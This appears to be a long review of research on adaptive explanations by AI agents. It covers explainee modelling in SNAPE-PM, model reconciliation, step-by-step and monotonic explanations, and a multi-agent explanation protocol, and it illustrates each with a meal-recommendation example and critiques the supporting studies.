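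The listener's attentiveness, a, affects how the program follows up on a fact the listener hasn't understood. In the program's model, a rephrasing succeeds with probability (1 + a)/2 and an example with probability a. For a listener with a = 0.4, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, so rephrasing is much safer. At a = 0.9 they are nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.9.

The explainee's cognitive load limits how much the program presents at once. The facts it presents together can have a total complexity of at most 5 × (1 − load), so at a load of 0.6 it can present two facts of complexity 1 or one fact of complexity 2.

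These assumptions are sensible, but Robrecht and colleagues chose the constants themselves, and they list learning the network's parameters from users as future work.

### Testing it on invented and real people

Robrecht and colleagues first ran SNAPE-PM on simulated explainees, which responded at random with fixed probabilities. The program explained the game to each of them 140 times.

| Simulated explainee | Silent | Clicks a face | Asks a question | Share of feedback that is positive | Average estimated expertise | Average length in turns |
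|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 10% | 50% | 40% | 90% | 0.79 | 135 |
| Ron | 60% | 30% | 10% | 80% | 0.61 | 173 |
| Harry | 40% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 0.47 | 375 |
| Neville | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 0.47 | 482 |

The program mostly gave Hermione and Ron new facts, but spent more of its turns with Harry and Neville going back over old ones. A fifth character, Luna, changed her behaviour every 30 steps. The program's estimate of her expertise dropped quickly when she stayed attentive but began to respond negatively. It recovered only slowly when she was inattentive and became positive again, because she gave the program so little evidence.

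This shows that the program adapts to the feedback it receives. It can't show that anyone understands the game better, because the explainees were simulated and didn't have to understand anything. The table also reveals a risk, since a polite person who clicks the smiling face whatever happens gives the same feedback as Hermione and would get the shortest explanation.

Real people also respond to software explainers much less than Hermione and Neville do. Robrecht and colleagues found that substantive responses, such as questions, made up only 0 to 10% of the possible feedback when the explainer was software, compared with 40% for Hermione and Neville. In small studies of people explaining things to each other, the range was 0 to 60%.

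*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) reports a test in which the Bielefeld group divided 199 online participants among three versions of the explainer. The baseline stated every fact once and allowed no feedback. The knowledge-only version used feedback to update its estimate of how well the participant understood each fact, but kept the four personal variables fixed. The full version updated those variables too. Participants then answered 32 questions about the rules and about what to do in particular positions, and their answers gave separate scores for general and deep understanding.

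| Version | Average length in turns | General understanding, compared with baseline | Deep understanding, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | – | – |
| Knowledge-only | 147 | no significant difference (p = 0.19) | no significant difference (p = 0.24) |
| Full | 146 | higher (p = 0.03) | higher (p = 0.04) |

The full version did not differ significantly from the knowledge-only version, which is the direct test of whether the four personal variables help. The researchers conclude that they do, because only the full version significantly beat the baseline. But the knowledge-only group's scores lay between those of the other two groups, so the extra variables may have helped a little or not at all.

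The comparison with the baseline also doesn't separate the effect of fitting the explanation to the explainee from the effects of length and being able to ask questions. People in the full version got almost twice as many turns and could ask questions, so they might have learned more even from a program that had no model of them. The experiment is decent evidence that this kind of interactive explanation can beat a fixed one, but much weaker evidence for the premise that the explanation has to fit the explainee.

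An earlier experiment by the group, with a simpler version of the program, provides more direct evidence. A version that kept adapting and one that adapted in a static way both improved general understanding compared with no adaptation, but only the first led to significantly higher deep understanding. This gives some support for updating the estimate during the conversation.

In the newer study, participants felt they had more control over both adaptive versions than over the baseline, but found them less consistent. They also rated the full version as less structured and less relevant. One reason may be that the program sometimes understood a question but explained something else first, because the answer was complex and depended on facts the person hadn't yet grasped. Unlike a teacher who did the same, the program didn't tell the person it was postponing the answer, so it seemed to ignore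 the question.

### Correcting the explainee's picture of the agent

All these models describe Ada by her traits or by how much of the agent's knowledge she shares. Another approach gives the agent a second full model, of how Ada thinks the agent decides, which may be wrong in places. An explanation then consists of corrections to this second model. Sreedharan and colleagues call this approach model reconciliation and credit the idea to a 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues.

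Model reconciliation was developed for robots that plan a series of actions. Let M be the robot's model of its task, and M′ what the person believes that model to be. The robot's plan is the best available in M, but M′ may allow a better one, which is why the person is puzzled. An explanation is a set of corrections to M′ that, once the person accepts them, make the robot's plan the best one in M′ too. Every correction has to bring M′ closer to M, so the robot can't justify its plan by making something up.

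The full list of differences between M and M′ always works as an explanation, but it may be very long. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of corrections that is still enough to explain, which they call a minimally complete explanation.

One example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm before it moves, or it may fall over. Its plan for delivering a block is to pick it up, tuck, move, and put it down. Someone who doesn't know about the risk will think that tucking is a waste of time. Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough, even though she also doesn't know that tucking lowers the robot's torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

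For Ada, say that her picture of the agent differs from R1 to R3 in three ways:

1. She doesn't know that R2 limits saturated fat to 5 g.
2. She thinks that R2 requires 15 g of protein, when it requires 20 g.
3. She doesn't know that R3 exists, so she thinks that the agent ignores what she avoids.

In her model, the curry and the steak both pass, and she can't see why the agent left the steak out. Correcting the protein figure changes nothing, since both dishes have more than 20 g. Telling her about R3 changes nothing either, since neither dish contains anything she avoids. But once she knows about the fat limit, the steak fails in her model too, and the curry comes out best. The minimally complete explanation is therefore a single condition: a dish can have at most 5 g of saturated fat. (For a robot's plan, a tie for first place is good enough. Here the curry has to win outright, because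 Ada wants to know why the steak is missing.)

To find this set, the program starts from the explainee's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on until one works. Three differences give seven possible combinations, but twenty give over a million. For a robot, each check may require solving a whole planning problem, so Sreedharan and colleagues also offer approximations that take less computation.

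The smallest explanation leaves Ada's other two mistakes uncorrected, and these could confuse her later. The same could happen to the person with the Fetch robot. If she learned that the robot has to lower its torso before it moves, she would think the plan lacked a step, because she still doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso. Some explanations are built so that later corrections can't overturn them, but they tend to be longer.

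The agent rarely knows exactly what Ada believes, so it may have to consider several versions of her model. If it is unsure about k separate points, there are 2ᵏ versions. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a rescue robot that is working in a damaged building and has a human commander with an outdated floor plan. The robot is unsure about four points, so the commander could have any of 16 models. Sreedharan and colleagues measure an explanation's robustness by adding up the probabilities of the models in which it works.

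For instance, suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Ada knows steak has more than 5 g of saturated fat. If it tells her only about the limit, the explanation has a robustness of 0.6. If it adds that this steak has 14 g, the robustness rises to 1. But she may already know this, and such additions get tedious when the agent is unsure about more points. The agent can instead ask what the person knows. If the rescue robot asks the commander whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed, and she does, its plan already makes sense to her and needs no explanation.

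If the agent has no estimate of the explainee's model, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that it could learn from other people's reactions which messages make a plan understandable, or assume that the explainee's model is a simplified version of its own. Both approaches share some of the weakness of a profile, since the agent treats Ada as a typical user until she shows otherwise.

Researchers have tested the method on people, using a simulated robot that moved around a building. Participants saw the robot's plan on a map with some details missing and could ask for explanations that filled them in. Sreedharan and colleagues report that a majority correctly judged whether the plan would work and whether it was the best one, and that a majority found the explanations useful and easy to understand. This shows that people can use such corrections, but not that a minimal set is better than some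 other explanation.

Model reconciliation assumes that once Ada's model is right, she will draw the right conclusion from it. That's reasonable with two dishes and one limit, but people can know all the rules of chess and still not see why a move is good. The method also covers only her beliefs about how the agent decides. Ada might accept that there is a 5 g limit but not know why anyone would want one, because R1 to R3 don't mention cholesterol. She would then still need an explanation, even though her model of the agent was correct.

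### How people do it

When people explain things to each other, they seem to rely less on a complete picture of the listener. Robrecht and colleagues build on an account in which explainer and explainee construct the explanation together. In this account, the explainer monitors how well the explainee is following and gives support that suits her current understanding (scaffolding). The explainee also shapes the process by asking questions, objecting, looking puzzled or trying out her own version.

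On this account, knowing Ada's traits beforehand isn't enough, because her understanding changes during the conversation, and what she needs explained may change with it. She might begin by asking why the agent chose curry, realise that she doesn't know what saturated fat does, and end up asking whether she can ever have steak again. No estimate made at the start could have included that last question, because it only occurred to her during the conversation.

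All four kinds of explainee model have this problem, since each describes Ada in relation to things somebody has already written down. SNAPE-PM tracks how well she understands each fact about Quarto, but the set of facts is the same for everyone. It is better at monitoring her understanding than at handling a change of subject.

People do sometimes explain by correcting the listener's model. In another study that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, participants had to explain to a teammate why a route was the best. They saw both the true map and the teammate's map. Most of their explanations matched the types the researchers had defined, and when they had to keep the information to a minimum, the majority gave minimally complete explanations. The study shows that people pick out the relevant differences once they know them. It provides little evidence of how well people discover those differences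 in a real conversation, because the participants could see both maps.

### Are explainee models wrong, intrusive or unnecessary?

Explainee models are often wrong. In the test on 199 people, both adaptive versions of SNAPE-PM tended to estimate cautiously what someone had understood, so they explained too much or too little. A system that infers expertise from clicks on smiling faces will also misjudge anyone who clicks them for other reasons.

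A wrong estimate does less harm if the explainee can correct it easily. People often say things like "I play a lot of board games" or "Slow down, you've lost me", and an explainer would learn more from either remark than from a dozen clicks. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* lists such remarks among the things that SNAPE-PM can't yet use. The program also can't ask people about their expertise. Ada's agent could show her its guess ("I'm assuming you know what saturated fat is") and let her object.

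Intrusion is a more serious worry for some models than for others. A record of what Ada has told her agent contains little that she didn't choose to share. Spillner and colleagues would let an agent hold far more personal information about the user, including stress, sadness, fatigue, and facts about family and guests. SNAPE-PM infers people's mental effort from how fast they type and how much they delete, which few of them would expect. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that people can be harmed when they don't realise that a seemingly simple tool is modelling their minds, and give targeted advertising on social media as an example.

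The agent should therefore collect only what improves its explanations. On current evidence, that is mostly a record of what Ada has understood. Adding the four personal variables brought no significant gain over tracking knowledge alone, so it's hard to justify monitoring how she types.

A remaining objection is that the explainer doesn't need a model of an explainee who can ask questions. This objection has much merit. A question is much stronger evidence than an acknowledgement, and Spillner and colleagues say the simplest approach is to ask the user what she expected. Ada's agent could ask "Were you thinking of something else?", and she would say "steak", which no profile would have revealed.

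But people ask software few questions, as the Bielefeld figures show, and they can't ask about a gap they haven't noticed. The interviewees in Xuan and colleagues' study made up the missing information without realising it, so they had no reason to ask. In these cases, the agent can use an explainee model to raise points that Ada wouldn't raise herself, and to choose questions whose answers would change what it says next.

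It's still unclear how much an explainee model adds. To find out, researchers would have to compare an explainer that keeps such a model with one that keeps none but answers every question well. The Bielefeld study didn't make this comparison, because people in the baseline version couldn't ask questions. It also didn't include an explainer run entirely by a language model. A current language model would be a demanding comparison, because it can answer follow-up questions in plain language without anyone first building a model of the explainee.

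## Building an explanation up in steps

Even with a good estimate of what Ada knows, the agent has to decide what to tell her first and what to add later. According to the third premise, it should start with something simple and add complexity step by step. But an explanation can be complex in several ways, and simplifying it in one way can make it more complex in another.

### Measuring complexity

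Sreedharan and colleagues use an explanation's length as a first approximation of its complexity. For a set of rules, one can count the rules, the conditions in the longest rule, or the new concepts Ada has to learn. One can also measure depth, which is how many rules she has to apply one after another to get from the facts about a dish to a verdict.

Suppose that Ada avoids pork and shellfish, and compare two versions of the agent's rules:

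- **Flat:** Recommend a dish if it has at least 20 g of protein, at most 5 g of saturated fat, no pork and no shellfish.
- **Layered:** Recommend a dish if it is lean and allowed. A dish is lean if it has at least 20 g of protein and at most 5 g of saturated fat. A dish is allowed if it contains no pork and no shellfish.

| Measure | Flat | Layered |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 1 | 3 |
| Conditions in the longest rule | 4 | 2 |
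| Depth | 1 | 2 |
| New concepts | 0 | 2 |

Both versions accept exactly the same dishes. The layered one has fewer conditions per rule but is more complex on the other three measures.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity make rules harder to use. Participants used sets of rules to recommend food or medicine to imaginary aliens, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. They worked out a recommendation, checked one, or said whether it would change if one fact changed. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often conditions were repeated. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, in all three tasks and for both food and medicine.

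In earlier experiments of the same kind, described in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), naming new concepts consistently slowed people down. Lage and colleagues had expected people to work faster when a recurring combination of conditions got its own name. Longer rules, more rules and repeated conditions also slowed people down. People were less satisfied with more complex explanations, but complexity had much less effect on how often they answered correctly.

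So Ada would probably need more time for the layered version at first. But the 2019 study isn't a good test of whether new concepts help later, because the researchers used a different alien for each question to stop participants from carrying over what they had learned. Ada talks to the same agent every evening, so once she knows what it means by "lean", the agent can use the word again without explaining it.

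### Four kinds of increment

Say the agent's first answer is "I recommended the curry because it suits your goal." It can add to this in four ways:

- **More depth.** The agent gives the reason behind a rule: "I limit saturated fat because eating a lot of it tends to raise cholesterol."
- **More scope.** The agent goes from one dish to the general rule. "The steak has 14 g of saturated fat, and the limit is 5 g" becomes "I leave out every dish with more than 5 g."
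- **Less abstraction.** The agent replaces a general term with what it stands for. "It suits your goal" becomes "It has 24 g of protein and 3 g of saturated fat."
- **More exactness.** If the agent decides with a neural network, it can describe the network more closely. Where three rules reproduced 92 of the network's verdicts on 100 dishes, nine rules might reproduce 97.

Only some of these make the explanation more complex for Ada. The sentence about cholesterol adds a step to the reasoning, and a new concept if she hasn't heard of the link. The general rule about saturated fat has a single condition, like the statement about the steak. Replacing "suits your goal" with grams adds numbers but removes a vague term, so Ada may find the second version easier.

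Making the explanation more exact also makes it more complex, and Ada gains little from that here. She has to read six more rules to get five more verdicts right out of a hundred. If three rules already give the network's verdicts on the curry and the steak, the other six don't help with her question. They would be more useful to someone who has to check how the network behaves across all dishes.

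Making an explanation more exact can also force the agent to retract an earlier statement. Ada may have learned from the three rules that a dish with enough protein and little saturated fat always gets recommended. But one of the six new rules rejects a bean stew with 22 g of protein and 4 g of saturated fat because it's too salty. The other three kinds of increment don't contradict earlier statements that were correct.

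The premise is therefore more plausible if it means that each piece should be easy to follow given the pieces before it, which doesn't require each piece to be more complex than the last.

### Choosing the level of detail

An agent may not know whether it is talking to a beginner or an expert. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) presents a method that infers what it can about the user's expertise from her question. The method assumes that her model of the task is the robot's own model with some details missing. It arranges all the models she could have from the most detailed to the least, removing one detail at each step.

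Here is how it would work for Ada, if she knows how much saturated fat steak has:

1. Her model could be missing the minimum for protein, the limit on saturated fat, or the rule about foods she avoids. That makes 2³ = 8 possible models.
2. She asks, "Why not steak?" If she knew about the fat limit, she would see that steak exceeds it. So the agent discards the four models that include the limit.
3. From the four that remain, the agent picks the coarsest, in which Ada knows none of the three details. Adding details to a model can only rule out more dishes. So an explanation that rules out the steak in this model also rules it out in the other three.
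4. The agent looks for the cheapest set of details that rules out the steak. It finds the fat limit, tells Ada about it, and stops.

The agent never learns which of the four models is Ada's, and it doesn't need to.

When the user has several alternatives in mind, finding the lowest-cost explanation can take a very long time. As a shortcut, the program can repeatedly pick the detail with the lowest cost per alternative ruled out, until no alternatives are left. If Ada asks about both the steak and a pasta dish with 12 g of saturated fat and 15 g of protein, the fat limit rules out both and the protein minimum rules out only the pasta. If the two details have equal cost, the agent would mention only the fat limit.

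According to the paper, the shortcut costs at most ln k times the minimum, where k is the largest number of alternatives that one detail can rule out. This can't be quite right, because the cost would then be zero when k = 1. The usual bound for problems of this type is (1 + ln k) times the minimum.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the program on 30 problems in each of five standard planning domains. They measured an explanation's size by the number of changes it makes to the user's model. For a Mars rover and four alternatives, supplying every missing detail would have taken 193 changes on average, whereas the smallest explanation took 10.9. The shortcut found explanations that took 11.4 changes, and needed 49 seconds instead of 204. The tests had no human participants, so they show only that short explanations exist and that a program can find them fairly quickly.

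They also demonstrated the approach on a robot that puts away groceries and needs a person's help to put a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A beginner asks why the robot doesn't do it alone, and the robot answers in terms of what it can reach. An expert suggests a specific way to grip the jar, and the robot explains that its arm would hit the table if it gripped the jar that low.

Fitting the answer to the question is sensible, because it's hard to suggest a specific grip without knowing something about robot arms. But experts also ask simple questions. A dietitian who asks "Why not steak?" would get the same answer as Ada and would have to ask again to get more. The method also assumes that the user's model is incomplete but never wrong, so it can't deal with someone who thinks the protein minimum is 15 g.

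### Putting the pieces in order

Once the agent knows which facts to mention, it has to choose their order. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) assumes that people revise their plans after every new fact and that each revision takes effort. The best order is then the one that requires the least total effort.

For example, suppose Ada wants steak for dinner, with sausages as her second choice and curry as her third. The agent has to tell her that steak and sausages both exceed the fat limit. If it mentions the steak first, she switches to sausages, and then to curry when she hears about the sausages. If it mentions the sausages first, she still plans to have steak, and then switches straight to curry when she hears about the steak. The second order saves her the effort of an extra change of plan. But she asked about steak, and may wonder why the agent is talking about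 sausages, so the order that saves effort isn't always the best answer to a question.

Zakershahrak and colleagues had the program learn the measure of effort instead of fixing it beforehand. They gave it several measures of how much a plan changes, such as the number of edits that turn the old plan into the new one, along with features specific to each task. The program learned how much weight to give each from the orders that people chose themselves.

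In the first task, participants guided someone out of an office building damaged by an earthquake and decided which obstacles to mention first. The program learned from 66 responses and then predicted the order in 23 of 27 new ones. This shows that people's choices follow a pattern, but it is less clear what the pattern is. The paper defines the best order as the one with the lowest total, but its formula for choosing an order maximises that total, and the weights it reports for changes of plan are positive. Taken literally, the formula would favour orders that cause more changes.

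The second task tested whether a learned order helps the listener. Participants had to find the fastest safe route through a damaged nuclear plant and found out one by one which passages were dangerous.

| Order of the facts | Participants | Found the correct plan | Workload (lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from people's choices | 27 | 26 (96%) | 41.93 |
| Random | 48 | 41 (85%) | 52.47 |
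| By distance from the start | 12 | 8 (67%) | 58.35 |

People reported a significantly lower workload with the learned order, but the evidence that it led to better plans is weak. Fisher's exact test on the first two rows gives p ≈ 0.25, so that difference could easily be due to chance, and the third group had only 12 people. The researchers also excluded 76 of the 163 people they recruited for failing a check question or taking more than four minutes. Excluding so many people after they have seen the explanations can distort the comparison, especially if some orders made people slower than others.

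An explanation that takes little effort in total can still include a hard step. An earlier paper, *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019), describes a good explanation as one that limits the effort at each step. Suppose the steps take 1, 1 and 6 units of effort in one order, and 3, 3 and 3 in another. The first order has the lower total, 8 compared with 9, but if Ada can't manage a step harder than 4, she will get lost at the last one. For an agent that adds pieces one at a time, the limit on each step seems more important than the total.

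### Answers that later facts overturn

A short answer can convince Ada now and stop making sense when she learns something else. Suppose she has three things wrong:

- She doesn't know about the limit of 5 g of saturated fat.
- She thinks that the agent requires 15 g of protein, when it requires 20 g.
- She thinks that the curry has 18 g of protein, when it has 24 g.

Ada asks why the agent chose curry over steak. The shortest sufficient answer is that the steak exceeds the fat limit. Ada still thinks the curry passes, because she believes it has 18 g of protein and the minimum is 15 g. A week later, the agent mentions that it requires 20 g of protein. Ada now thinks the curry should have failed, and the first explanation looks wrong to her, even though everything the agent said was true.

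Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can overturn it. In the example, the shortest monotonic explanation is that the limit on saturated fat is 5 g and the curry has 24 g of protein. Once Ada knows both facts, the curry will still pass if she later learns the real protein minimum.

To find the shortest monotonic explanation, a program starts from the true model rather than the explainee's and removes corrections. It looks for the largest set of corrections it can leave out such that the decision still makes sense whichever of them the explainee learns later. Ada's agent can safely leave out only the protein minimum. If it leaves out the curry's protein content, the curry falls short of the minimum in her model, and if it leaves out the fat limit, the steak becomes an option again.

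An agent that explains in steps can sometimes start with the shortest answer and still avoid this confusion by choosing carefully what to explain next. For example, after the robot Fetch tells its user that it can only move with its arm tucked in, it should tell her that tucking the arm also lowers its torso. Its plan will then still make sense to her when she learns that it has to lower its torso before it moves.

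This won't always work, because the agent may not control what Ada learns next, and she could read about the protein minimum elsewhere. Sreedharan and colleagues also point out that the shortest sufficient answer isn't always part of the shortest monotonic one, so an agent that begins with it may end up saying more in total. Starting with the monotonic explanation avoids both problems but makes the first answer longer. It seems worthwhile when a later surprise would be harmful, for instance if a user might skip a step that keeps a robot from falling over.

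Monotonicity only ensures that the agent won't have to correct what it has said about the model it is explaining. If R2 approximates a neural network, the agent may later have to mention exceptions that R2 doesn't contain. It can reduce this risk by keeping its first answer narrow. For example, "The steak was over the limit" can stay true despite exceptions that would make "I recommend every dish within both limits" false.

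### Does it help to start simple?

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this by teaching people to sort. Merge sort, an efficient sorting method, repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones. For example, to merge the sorted lists 2, 5 and 4, 6, you repeatedly compare the first remaining number in each and take the smaller one, which gives 2, 4, 5, 6. Merging is one part of merge sort and is simpler to learn than the whole method.

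Learning the component first should make the rest easier. When the researchers' learning program could already merge, it could describe sorting with three rules instead of five, which narrows the search. The formula from the Island Game study gives about a trillion candidate programs of five rules, assuming two rule templates and five basic actions. Adding merging as a sixth action and cutting the number of rules to three leaves about 80 million.

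The participants worked with pictures of fruit, whose weights they could compare only two at a time on a balance. Half practised merging before sorting, and half practised sorting first. In each half, some also got explanations of merging in words and pictures, based on rules the program had learned. Everyone took a sorting test at the end, and the researchers scored each answer by how closely it matched the correct order. They recruited 124 people online and analysed the results of the 79 who scored near the average on a reasoning test.

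People who learned merging first did significantly better at sorting (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations did not significantly affect merging or sorting scores, and there was no evidence that they worked better in one order than the other.

This is the best direct evidence for starting simple, but the result has another possible explanation. Since the sorting test always came last, people who learned merging first went from sorting practice almost straight to the test. The others did merging practice and a merging test in between, so they may have done worse because they had forgotten more or were more tired of the task. A fairer experiment would put the same delay between sorting practice and the sorting test in both groups.

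Ai and colleagues also compared the participants' choices of which fruits to weigh with known sorting methods. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the share of attempts that resembled merge sort rose from 2.5% in practice to 10% in the test. Among those who learned merging first with explanations, it rose only from 0% to 2.5%, but the share that resembled quicksort, another efficient method, rose from 17.5% to 23.8%. The researchers take this as a sign that people rediscovered efficient methods, but with about 20 people in each group, the changes are too small to be convincing.

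This study and the one on the nuclear plant both gave people the pieces of an explanation in a fixed order, regardless of how they responded, so neither tested the kind of explanation that the Expectation plan describes. They provide some evidence that order matters, but don't show that it helps to wait for a response before adding more.

Recordings of people explaining things to each other could show how they build up an explanation in steps. Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022), in *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*, transcribed 65 dialogues from *5 Levels*, a *Wired* magazine video series that explains each of 13 topics to five people with different levels of knowledge. Five professionals labelled each of the 1,550 turns with its topic, its type of utterance (such as a question) and its role in the explanation. A language model predicted these labels better when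 it had information about the sequence of turns, which suggests that what people do at one point in an explanation depends on what came before.

The dialogues are useful for studying how explanations for beginners and experts differ. They are less useful for deciding whether one person should hear the explanations in order, from simple to technical, because each level has a different listener. If a simple explanation works for a beginner and a technical one works for an expert, that is a reason to fit the explanation to the listener, but it doesn't show that the expert should hear the simple one first.

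*Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (2024) describes a later collection of dialogues, each following one explainee over several turns. The dialogues come from a Reddit forum where people ask for easy explanations and often respond with further questions. The researchers took the 100 threads with the most comments from each month of 2019 to 2021 and kept those with at least six turns. This selects for cases in which people had more to say after the first answer, so the collection can show how people extend an explanation but not how often they need to.

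### Stopping early or telling everything at once

For the Mars rover, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that once the first answer resolves the user's question, extra details are unnecessary and may overwhelm and confuse her. They didn't test this on people, but the experiments with alien recipes and medicines partly support it, since people took longer to use more complex explanations and found them less satisfying.

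The agent also doesn't have to say everything that might be useful, because Ada can ask for more. Suppose an extra piece takes her 20 seconds to read, and asking for it takes another 10. If she needs it with probability p, offering it at once takes 20 seconds, and waiting for her to ask takes 30p seconds on average. Waiting is faster on average if p is below two thirds. But this assumes she notices when she needs the piece. If she is likely to fill the gap with a wrong guess, as the interviewees in the credit-card study did, the agent should volunteer it even when p is much lower.

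How much the agent should say also depends on what Ada wants to do with the explanation. To choose between curry and steak, she only needs the fat limit. To predict what the agent will recommend next week, she also needs the protein minimum and the rule about avoided foods. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, who varied the completeness of explanations of a recommendation system and found that completeness was important for understanding the system accurately. They also cite research on medical decision aids in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, had the opposite effects.

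There is a good case for skipping the steps with experts. A dietitian who wants to check the agent knows why saturated fat matters and can read R1 to R3 in a few seconds. Giving her one rule at a time would waste her time and could hide errors. If one rule makes an exception to another, she can only judge the result when she sees both. The studies of order don't count against this, because the sorting experiment was aimed at people without a background in programming, and participants in the nuclear plant couldn't have known beforehand which passages were dangerous.

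But even experts may not want the full explanation every time. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) points out that a user may start as a novice and learn, may want high-level and detailed explanations side by side, or may want to switch between them. The dietitian might need all the rules when she first reviews the agent, but only "too much saturated fat" when she looks up a single dish a month later. The agent can show both on one screen, with the short answer above the rules.

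## The rules of an explanation dialogue

According to the fourth premise, an agent that explains in steps can only find out which piece to add next by interacting with the explainee. Interaction helps only if the explainee can tell the agent what she is missing and the agent acts on it. The explanation protocol largely determines whether this happens, because it limits what each side can say and when.

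### Thirteen messages

Ciatto, Magnini and colleagues (2023), in *A General-Purpose Protocol for Multi-Agent based Explanations*, set out a protocol for agents that recommend things and explain their recommendations. The Expectation project funded the work. There are two roles. The explainee opens the exchange by asking for a recommendation, and the explainer responds. Their messages can contain five kinds of content:

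- **Q**, the query, such as "What should I cook tonight?"
- **R**, a recommendation. R′ is an alternative that the explainee brings up.
- **E**, an explanation.
- **F**, a lasting fact about the explainee that rules out a recommendation, such as being vegetarian.
- **M**, her reason for rejecting a recommendation, such as not wanting meat today.

These are the thirteen types of message, with optional content in brackets:

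| Message | Sender | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Explainee | Q | Ask for a recommendation |
| Recommendation | Explainer | Q, R | Recommend R |
| Why | Explainee | Q, R | Ask for the reasons behind R |
| WhyNot | Explainee | Q, R, R′ | Ask why R rather than R′ |
| Details | Explainer | Q, R, E | Explain R |
| Unclear | Explainee | Q, R, E | Ask for a better explanation than E |
| Comparison | Explainer | Q, R, R′, E | Compare R with R′, which is also acceptable |
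| Invalid | Explainer | Q, R′, E | Explain why R′ is unacceptable |
| Accept | Explainee | Q, R, (E) | Take R |
| Disapprove | Explainee | Q, R, M, (E) | Reject R for the reason M |
| Collision | Explainee | Q, R, F, (E) | Reject R because it conflicts with F |
| Prefer | Explainee | Q, R, R′ | Choose R′ after a comparison |
| Override | Explainee | Q, R, R′ | Insist on R′ although the explainer called it invalid |

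Disapprove and Collision differ in what the agent should remember. If the agent suggests a steakhouse to a vegetarian, she sends Collision, and the agent should remember that she doesn't eat meat. If she just doesn't want meat today, she sends Disapprove, and the agent should forget that tomorrow. In both cases it then recommends something else.

Nearly every message repeats the query and the recommendation, because each message should contain everything its recipient needs to decide what to do next. Ciatto and colleagues borrowed this principle from the design of the web.

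The protocol doesn't specify the form of an explanation, which could be a sentence, a chart or a number. Ciatto and colleagues suggest using logic for both recommendations and explanations, which would suit Ada's agent well. Her query becomes a search for dishes that satisfy R1, and the curry is one solution. The chain of rules that leads to the curry explains the recommendation, and the condition that the steak violates explains why it isn't on the list.

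### Ada asks "why" and "why not"

In the first exchange, Ada wants to know why the agent chose the curry. The table leaves out content that only repeats an earlier message.

| Step | Sender | Message | New content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | Query | "What can I cook to lower my cholesterol?" |
| 2 | Agent | Recommendation | Lentil curry |
| 3 | Ada | Why | – |
| 4 | Agent | Details | "It has 24 g of protein and 3 g of saturated fat." |
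| 5 | Ada | Unclear | – |
| 6 | Agent | Details | "Eating a lot of saturated fat tends to raise cholesterol, so I leave out dishes with more than 5 g." |
| 7 | Ada | Accept | – |

Steps 4 and 5 form the "why" loop, which Ada can repeat until she accepts or rejects the curry. Ciatto and colleagues intend the loop for making explanations more specific or more general. The agent might explain one recommendation first and then how it recommends things in general. It might also switch from text to a picture. In their example, an agent recommends an Asian restaurant because it is close and well rated and the user likes sushi. When the user asks for more, the agent adds that it usually picks the highest-rated place within 1 km that matches the user's tastes.

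In the second exchange, Ada was expecting steak, and steps 1 and 2 are the same as before.

| Step | Sender | Message | New content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ada | WhyNot | Steak |
| 4 | Agent | Invalid | "The steak has 14 g of saturated fat, and the limit is 5 g." |
| 5 | Ada | Accept or Override | – |

If Ada had named a bean stew with 22 g of protein and 4 g of saturated fat, the agent would have sent Comparison instead of Invalid. The agent could say that both dishes fit her goal, and the curry has slightly more protein and less saturated fat. She could then accept the curry or send Prefer to choose the stew.

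WhyNot is the best feature of this protocol because it lets Ada name the alternative she has in mind. The Expectation prototype had to guess what users were comparing its recipe with.

Ciatto and colleagues call this a loop too, but their written rules allow only one pass, because any reply to Comparison or Invalid ends the exchange. If Ada doesn't understand why 14 g is too much, she can't send Unclear. She also can't send WhyNot after Details. If the agent's explanation of the curry makes her realise that she had steak in mind, she has to reject the curry or start again before she can ask about steak.

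Override lets Ada make the final decision, and the agent then has to update its knowledge. But Override has no field for a reason, so it isn't clear what the agent should learn. The agent should do nothing if Ada wants steak because it's her birthday, change R2 if her doctor has lifted the limit, and perhaps explain more if she doesn't believe that fat matters. Disapprove has a field for this kind of information, so adding one to Override would be easy.

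### Explanations only on request

The protocol replaced an earlier one that Buzcu, Varadhajaran and colleagues developed for the project's nutrition adviser and tried out on 53 people (*Explanation-Based Negotiation Protocol for Nutrition Virtual Coaching*, 2023). In the earlier version, the agent sent an explanation with every recipe. The user could accept the recipe, leave, or criticise the recipe, the explanation or both. The agent revised whatever the user criticised, and this continued until the user accepted or left, or time ran out.

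Ciatto and colleagues separated the two because an explanation nobody asked for can be redundant and take effort to read. Under the new rules, someone who is happy with the curry doesn't have to read about saturated fat. But the agent can no longer volunteer an explanation. The credit-card interviews showed that people don't always notice that they are missing something, and someone who doesn't notice won't send Why.

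The earlier protocol also let users be more specific by choosing from five criticisms of an explanation: it wasn't convincing, it didn't fit their case, it was incomplete, it wasn't clear enough, or they disagreed with it. The newer one has only Unclear. Suppose Ada sends it at step 5. She might not know what saturated fat is, why it matters, or how much is too much, but the agent receives the same message in each case. The message includes the explanation that was unclear, but has no field for which part was unclear or why.

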